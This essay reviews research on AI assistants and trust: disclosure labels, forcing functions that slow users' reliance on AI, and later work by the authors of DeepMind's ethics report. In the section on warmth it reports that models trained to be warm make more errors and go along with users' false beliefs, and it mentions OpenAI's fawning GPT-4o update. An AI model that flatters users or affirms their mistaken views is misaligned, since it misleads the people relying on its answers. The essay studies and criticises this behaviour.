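Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Working with AI to persuade*, showed each of 1,496 online participants a short message in favour of COVID-19 vaccination. Either GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, or the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had written the message. Regardless of who wrote it, the researchers labelled it as coming from the CDC, a doctor or AI, or gave it no label. On a five-point scale for strength of argument, GPT-3's messages averaged 3.93 with no label and 3.60 with the AI label.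 The CDC's messages hardly changed, averaging 3.60 with no label and 3.63 with the AI label. Participants' attitudes to vaccination were similar whatever the label.

The label made people less receptive to GPT-3's messages, but that doesn't mean it improved their judgment. The researchers had selected ten accurate GPT-3 messages, so participants had no bad advice to reject. Rating accurate messages lower because of the label looks more like excessive suspicion than a correction of excessive trust. To show better calibration, an experiment would have to mix true and false messages and find that the label reduced acceptance of the false ones more.

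The effect may also be fragile. Karinshak and colleagues excluded 120 people who couldn't correctly name the source of the message, so the results apply to people who noticed the label. Participants trusted AI less than they trusted doctors or the CDC, and once the researchers adjusted for that difference, messages with the AI label received the highest ratings. The researchers say the results may change as people become familiar with the technology. If the label works mainly because people are generally wary of AI, its effect will probably weaken as assistants become common.

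A separate reason to disclose AI use early comes from *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long et al.), which found that readers of professional-quality health messages didn't suspect AI when nobody mentioned it, but trusted the source substantially less when they later learned of it. The finding concerns the reputation of the organisation sending the message and doesn't show whether readers can tell good advice from bad.

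Disclosure helps even less when users already know they are talking to an AI, because it corrects no false belief. Manzini and colleagues cite evidence that people trust AI systems and form emotional bonds with them while knowing that the systems are machines. It would be more useful to tell these users that the assistant is unreliable on immigration law, say, or that hotels have paid to appear in its results.

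### Making users think first

Better information helps only if people use it. Akbulut and colleagues suggest cognitive forcing functions, such as a delay before the advice appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several with 199 online participants. Participants were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a pictured meal with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time about which ingredient to remove.

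Each participant worked with two of several designs. The plain designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Depending on the forcing design, participants had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another design had no AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, participants using the plain designs followed it 64% of the time. With forcing functions this fell to 48%, and correct choices rose from 8% to 27%. Participants without AI got 49% right on the same questions, so bad advice still made people much less accurate. For the complete decision, which included choosing the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which wasn't a statistically significant difference.

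Forcing functions did not improve results across all questions. Participants made the best complete choice 33% of the time with them and 35% with the plain designs, against 17% with no AI. Forcing functions helped when the AI's advice was bad and may have hurt slightly when it was good, though the difference in the totals is too small to be sure. The confidence notes did not significantly outperform explanations alone, which suggests that more specific disclosure may not be enough.

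The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11% correct on complete decisions, while others did not improve significantly. Buçinca and colleagues also found that participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which gives companies competing for users a reason not to adopt them.

Some of these designs seem hard to apply to an assistant that acts for its user. A pause before a payment is easy to add, but asking users to plan a whole holiday before they see the assistant's plan would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. Forcing functions also depend on the user having some judgement of their own. Most people can make a reasonable guess about the carbohydrates in a meal, but a user who knows nothing about pensions gains little from thinking about them for 30 seconds. For the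 unfamiliar tasks that worry Manzini and colleagues, a second opinion would probably help more.

The experiment also supports a warning by Akbulut and colleagues in chapter 10 that questionnaires and interviews can miss overreliance that users aren't aware of. They recommend watching how people behave in realistic decisions. In the meal task, average stated trust didn't differ significantly between the plain designs (3.91 out of five) and the forcing designs (3.72), but the rate at which people followed the AI to the wrong ingredient differed by 16 percentage points. By this standard, the vaccination study is weak evidence about overreliance, because participants rated a message and never had to act on it. Behavioural tests, however, require researchers to know the right answer, which they rarely do for questions such as whether someone should change jobs.

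### Warmth and error rates

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) studied the model itself, rather than interventions that act on the user, such as labels and delays. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five language models on the rewritten conversations. They then compared each model with its original version on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

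The final version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), reports that warm models' error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models' rates, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. In the invented example of 100 answers, a drop of about seven points would leave 73 right answers instead of 80, while the assistant's warm manner would give the user more reason to accept all 100.

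Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any retraining would have the same effect. They trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept most of their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the change. Instructing two of the models to be warm, without retraining them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

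The study measured models' errors without involving users, so it can't show how many people would have believed the wrong answers. It also doesn't establish that every warm assistant must be less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth and accuracy may not be independent "by default", which leaves room for training methods that protect both. But the study does add a risk that chapter 12 largely leaves out, which is that making an assistant friendlier may make its answers less accurate. Manzini and colleagues allow that a friendly manner can be appropriate, as with an AI tutor that encourages children to work with it without giving them false ideas about its abilities or its loyalties. Their concern is how friendliness affects the child's beliefs. If it can also affect the tutor's answers, the developer should test the friendly version's arithmetic separately, including with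 a pupil who is upset and sure of the wrong answer.

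## Reviews of the report and its authors' later work, 2024 to 2026

Early reviews of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* mostly praised or summarised it. A week after its release, Maynard wrote in *Are we ready to navigate the complex ethics of advanced AI assistants?* that it was one of the most thoughtful papers on responsible AI development he had read in a while, and he recommended it to anyone who builds or deploys assistants. His list of the report's guiding questions included whether human-like assistants are morally problematic and, if so, whether they might still be permissible under certain conditions.

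The Decoder's *Google DeepMind researchers call for limits on AI that mimics humans* summarizes the report without criticism but gives a firmer impression than the report does. One of its subheadings reads "AI should not be humanized". The text below it is more cautious and mentions restrictions on human-like elements only as one possible measure, and Chapter 20 is just as tentative.

On 3 February 2026 the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects published frameworks of AI risks, featured the report. Its entry lists 20 risks that Gabriel and colleagues identify. Five concern value alignment, safety and misuse, eight the interaction between people and assistants, and seven society at large. The interaction group includes emotional dependence, material dependence and harm from undue trust as separate risks, but the entry does not list overreliance as a risk of its own.

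The list also omits users who trust a good assistant too little, a problem chapter 12 treats as serious. A developer who used the list as a checklist could make users too suspicious of its assistant and count that as progress.

### Hendrix's questions to Gabriel and Vallor

Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, a non-profit outlet on technology and democracy, asked two of the authors harder questions in an interview, *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants* (Hendrix, 2024). He spoke with Gabriel and with Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who co-wrote chapter 11.

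Gabriel's main concern about human-like assistants was that people who open up to them also place trust in the company behind them, and may later find it hard to stop using the product. He thought that someone would probably build such assistants if people wanted them, so the task was to make sure that users' trust isn't misplaced and that users have lasting support. He cited a study in which about 90% of Replika users saw their companions as human-like, and said that preliminary evidence did not show this to be necessarily harmful.

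Vallor sounded more alarmed. She called the present moment dangerous because assistants can convincingly claim to feel and care, although she considered them no more like human agents than calculators are. She added that this illusion is very attractive commercially.

Hendrix then raised the Replika user who liked having a companion without baggage, and remarked that his own wife corrects him with a look when he says something foolish. Vallor replied by imagining an assistant with a friction dial that users could turn up to make conversation more interesting. She doubted that this would preserve the value of friction, because people sometimes need the kind they would never choose. She compared people who lack it to those who cannot feel physical pain and so injure themselves badly. The comparison is limited because pain usually signals real damage, while a friend's criticism may be wrong,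 so an assistant that disagreed more often would help its user only if it had good grounds.

Vallor also discussed the value of care more broadly than chapter 11, which is mostly about what developers owe to users. She worried that assistants could make people so capable on their own that they no longer feel any need to help others. Gabriel pointed out that an assistant gives up nothing when it offers care, unlike a human carer, who sacrifices time and personal projects. But he added that it could be endlessly patient with someone who has dementia, a point he credited to their co-author Joel Lehman.

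The two differed most when Hendrix asked whether the industry, or even the current form of capitalism, is fit to deploy such technology. Gabriel said people who develop it can see some of what is coming and so have a responsibility to think ahead. He thought a flattering assistant might look like a wonderful product but could not be the basis of anything viable in the long term. Vallor answered that commercial incentives are misaligned with the outcomes people want. She hoped AI developers would come to accept duties of care, as doctors did over a long period, but said regulation or public resistance might have to drive the change. She also wanted the public to share the power to decide, rather than merely be heard.

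OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports each of them in part. The company withdrew the fawning update, which fits Gabriel's argument, but later brought the model back for customers who missed its warmth. Companies may have as much commercial reason to keep flattery that users enjoy as to remove flattery that users find embarrassing.

An obvious objection to the report is that most of its authors worked for a company that sells assistants. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, and readers can assess an ethical argument without Google's data. The objection is stronger against what the report leaves out, since firm rules on emotional dependence or on closing a service could cost Google money. The report argues in Chapter 12 that outsiders have to check what companies do, and the same reasoning applies to a company's account of its own duties.

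### The trust paper

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues presented a revised version of their argument from chapter 12 at the FAccT conference in June 2024, with Kevin McKee and Verena Rieser as additional co-authors. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024) keeps the chapter's three levels of safeguards and its distinction between competence and alignment. The main change is that it replaces the question of when trust is well calibrated with the question of when trust is "justified".

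Manzini and colleagues use "justified" in two senses, which a footnote separates. In one sense, trust is justified if the assistant really is trustworthy. In the other, it is justified if the user has good reasons to think so, given the available evidence. If the company in the holiday example published a convincing audit that falsely stated that no hotel had paid for placement, a user who read it would have good reasons to trust the assistant, but her trust would be misplaced. Manzini and colleagues say that actual trustworthiness is what ultimately matters, but that people have to act on the evidence they have. The quality of that evidence is therefore crucial, which explains why they present all three levels of safeguards as sources of evidence for users.

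The paper also states the conditions for trustworthiness more exactly. An assistant must be able to do what it is supposed to do, and it must be aligned with its users' values and interests. Its developers therefore need the competence to make it capable, and the competence, motives and commitments to make it aligned. So the four combinations of trust are not independent. On this account, a developer who lacks the right commitments cannot provide a trustworthy assistant.

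Chapter 12 barely explained trust in a developer's competence. The paper describes it as the belief that a developer can build something that works as expected and provide technical assurance that it is safe. Manzini and colleagues think research on trust in AI often neglects the danger of believing this too readily. The danger grows when assistants serve essential needs that a software company may know little about, such as independent living.

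Manzini and colleagues answer the philosophers' "category error" objection by arguing that the concept of trust can apply to AI systems. They reason that trust always involves uncertainty, and that AI systems are often too complex and opaque to predict from their past behaviour. This is not fully convincing, because uncertainty may be necessary for trust, but it doesn't give AI systems the motives and commitments that the critics find missing. An old car is also unpredictable, and its owner can depend on it nervously without trusting it in the philosophers' sense. Manzini and colleagues concede that an AI system cannot truly betray anyone.

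They are more convincing when they distinguish trust from confidence. A patient may know nothing about hospital staff's motives and still expect good treatment, because professional rules and laws govern the staff's conduct. Some philosophers conclude that people who cannot judge others' motives should depend on such guarantees instead of trust, particularly if the other party may have competing interests. Most users of assistants are in this position with the developer.

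The paper leaves out most of the chapter's review of experiments on robots, virtual agents and embedded AI. Manzini and colleagues explain that laboratory studies tend to examine the machine apart from the company behind it, and that some mainly aim to learn how to win users' trust. They warn that companies could use such findings to make people trust assistants when they shouldn't. In a statement on their own perspective, they acknowledge that they draw on Western philosophy and that people with other backgrounds might have made different recommendations. The statement doesn't discuss the fact that all six worked for Google.

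### The papers on relationships and human-likeness

Two more papers appeared at the 2024 conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues keep chapter 11's minimal standard and its four values, and strengthen the argument at its weakest point, the comparison with human relationships. They move the problem of missing reciprocity from a footnote into the main text. They also add that people value some relationships that are not fully reciprocal, such as those between parents and children, and that some of the risks arise because an assistant differs from a person.

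One such difference is that ordinary sanctions, such as anger or disappointment, have no effect on an assistant, whereas a manipulative friend may mind losing someone's respect. Users can still put pressure on the company, as they did when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, but many of them have to complain at once and know what they are complaining about.

Manzini and colleagues also expect general-purpose assistants to constantly blur the roles of different types of assistant, which makes it hard to decide what norms apply to each. For example, a young person learning to code with an AI tutor may start telling it about private troubles, believing it can help with those too. A law that covered only products sold as companions would not protect this pupil or the people who became attached to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model.

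The paper repeats the rule against intentionally creating emotional dependence and gives the recently bereaved as an example of people who need extra protection. The example is relevant because developers can now model assistants on real people, possibly including the dead.

The paper on human-likeness stays closest to its chapter in the report. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) list the same five near-term harms and three hypothetical ones. They ask developers to weigh the benefits of each human-like feature against the likelihood and severity of harm, and to consider ruling out any feature that could cause especially severe harm, whatever its benefits. They suggest that developers may need a way to refer risky cases to human professionals if an assistant's friendliness could make users psychologically dependent.

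They do not use the word "overreliance" entirely consistently. In the list of harms, it means misplaced trust in an assistant's competence, as it does in chapter 10. The introduction also mentions "emotional overreliance", which is closer to what the relationships paper calls emotional dependence. The two problems need different remedies, because correcting an assistant's legal advice does not help someone who is emotionally dependent on the assistant.

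### From single replies to long conversations

Akbulut and colleagues also observed that developers had few ways to evaluate human-like behaviour in their models. Several members of the group then worked on a test for this behaviour with Lujain Ibrahim, who later led the research on warm models. Their paper, *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), tracks 14 behaviours through conversations between a model and a simulated user. They also recruited 1,101 people and found that these behaviours predicted how human-like real users thought a model was.

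All the models they tested behaved similarly, tending to build a relationship with the user, for instance by expressing empathy, and to speak in the first person. Most of the behaviours first appeared after several exchanges, so a developer who checked only single replies would miss them. The test measures how human-like a model seems, but a high score doesn't show that users will trust it too much or become dependent on it.

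Gabriel, Hannah Rose Kirk and others took up the longer-term problem in *Why Human–AI Relationships Need Socioaffective Alignment* (2025). They define "socioaffective alignment" as how well an AI system behaves within a relationship that, as it develops, changes the user's preferences and perceptions. A system that gives users what they want may have helped to shape those wants. The paper describes conflicts within a single person, such as between comfort now and well-being later, or between enjoying an AI companion and wanting to keep human ties.

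This develops a point from the relationships paper, which warned that clicks and ratings are a poor guide to what people would want after careful thought. Both versions of the argument leave a risk of paternalism, because a developer who aims at users' considered wishes has to estimate them and may overrule the wishes users express.

### Gabriel on human-likeness after 2024

Gabriel is still at Google DeepMind, where he leads the Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium*. He discussed human-likeness in AI assistants again in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry for the company's podcast. Google Workspace published a shortened version as *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025).

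Fry asked whether people should want to think of AI as though it were human. Gabriel said it "depends on the context". He found some human-like abilities very helpful, such as speaking natural language, because most people would rather talk to an assistant than type instructions. But he did not want people to forget what kind of interaction they were in. He suggested that an assistant might check in with users and push back on certain things, and he repeated that AI should not pretend to be human.

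He was fairly positive about companions. He mentioned evidence that they had improved users' mental health, and reports from users that practising conversations with a companion had helped them deal with other people. Such reports deserve some caution, since people who keep using a companion are more likely to be those it suits. The two-week experiment with students was less encouraging.

None of this clearly departs from the views expressed in 2024. Chapter 10 had already treated human-like features as harmful only in some circumstances, and Gabriel had told Hendrix that users might reasonably want a friendly, human-like assistant as long as they knew what it was. A developer can meet one of his two limits more easily than the other, because an assistant can state in its first message that it is an AI, but users may lose sight of that over months of conversation.
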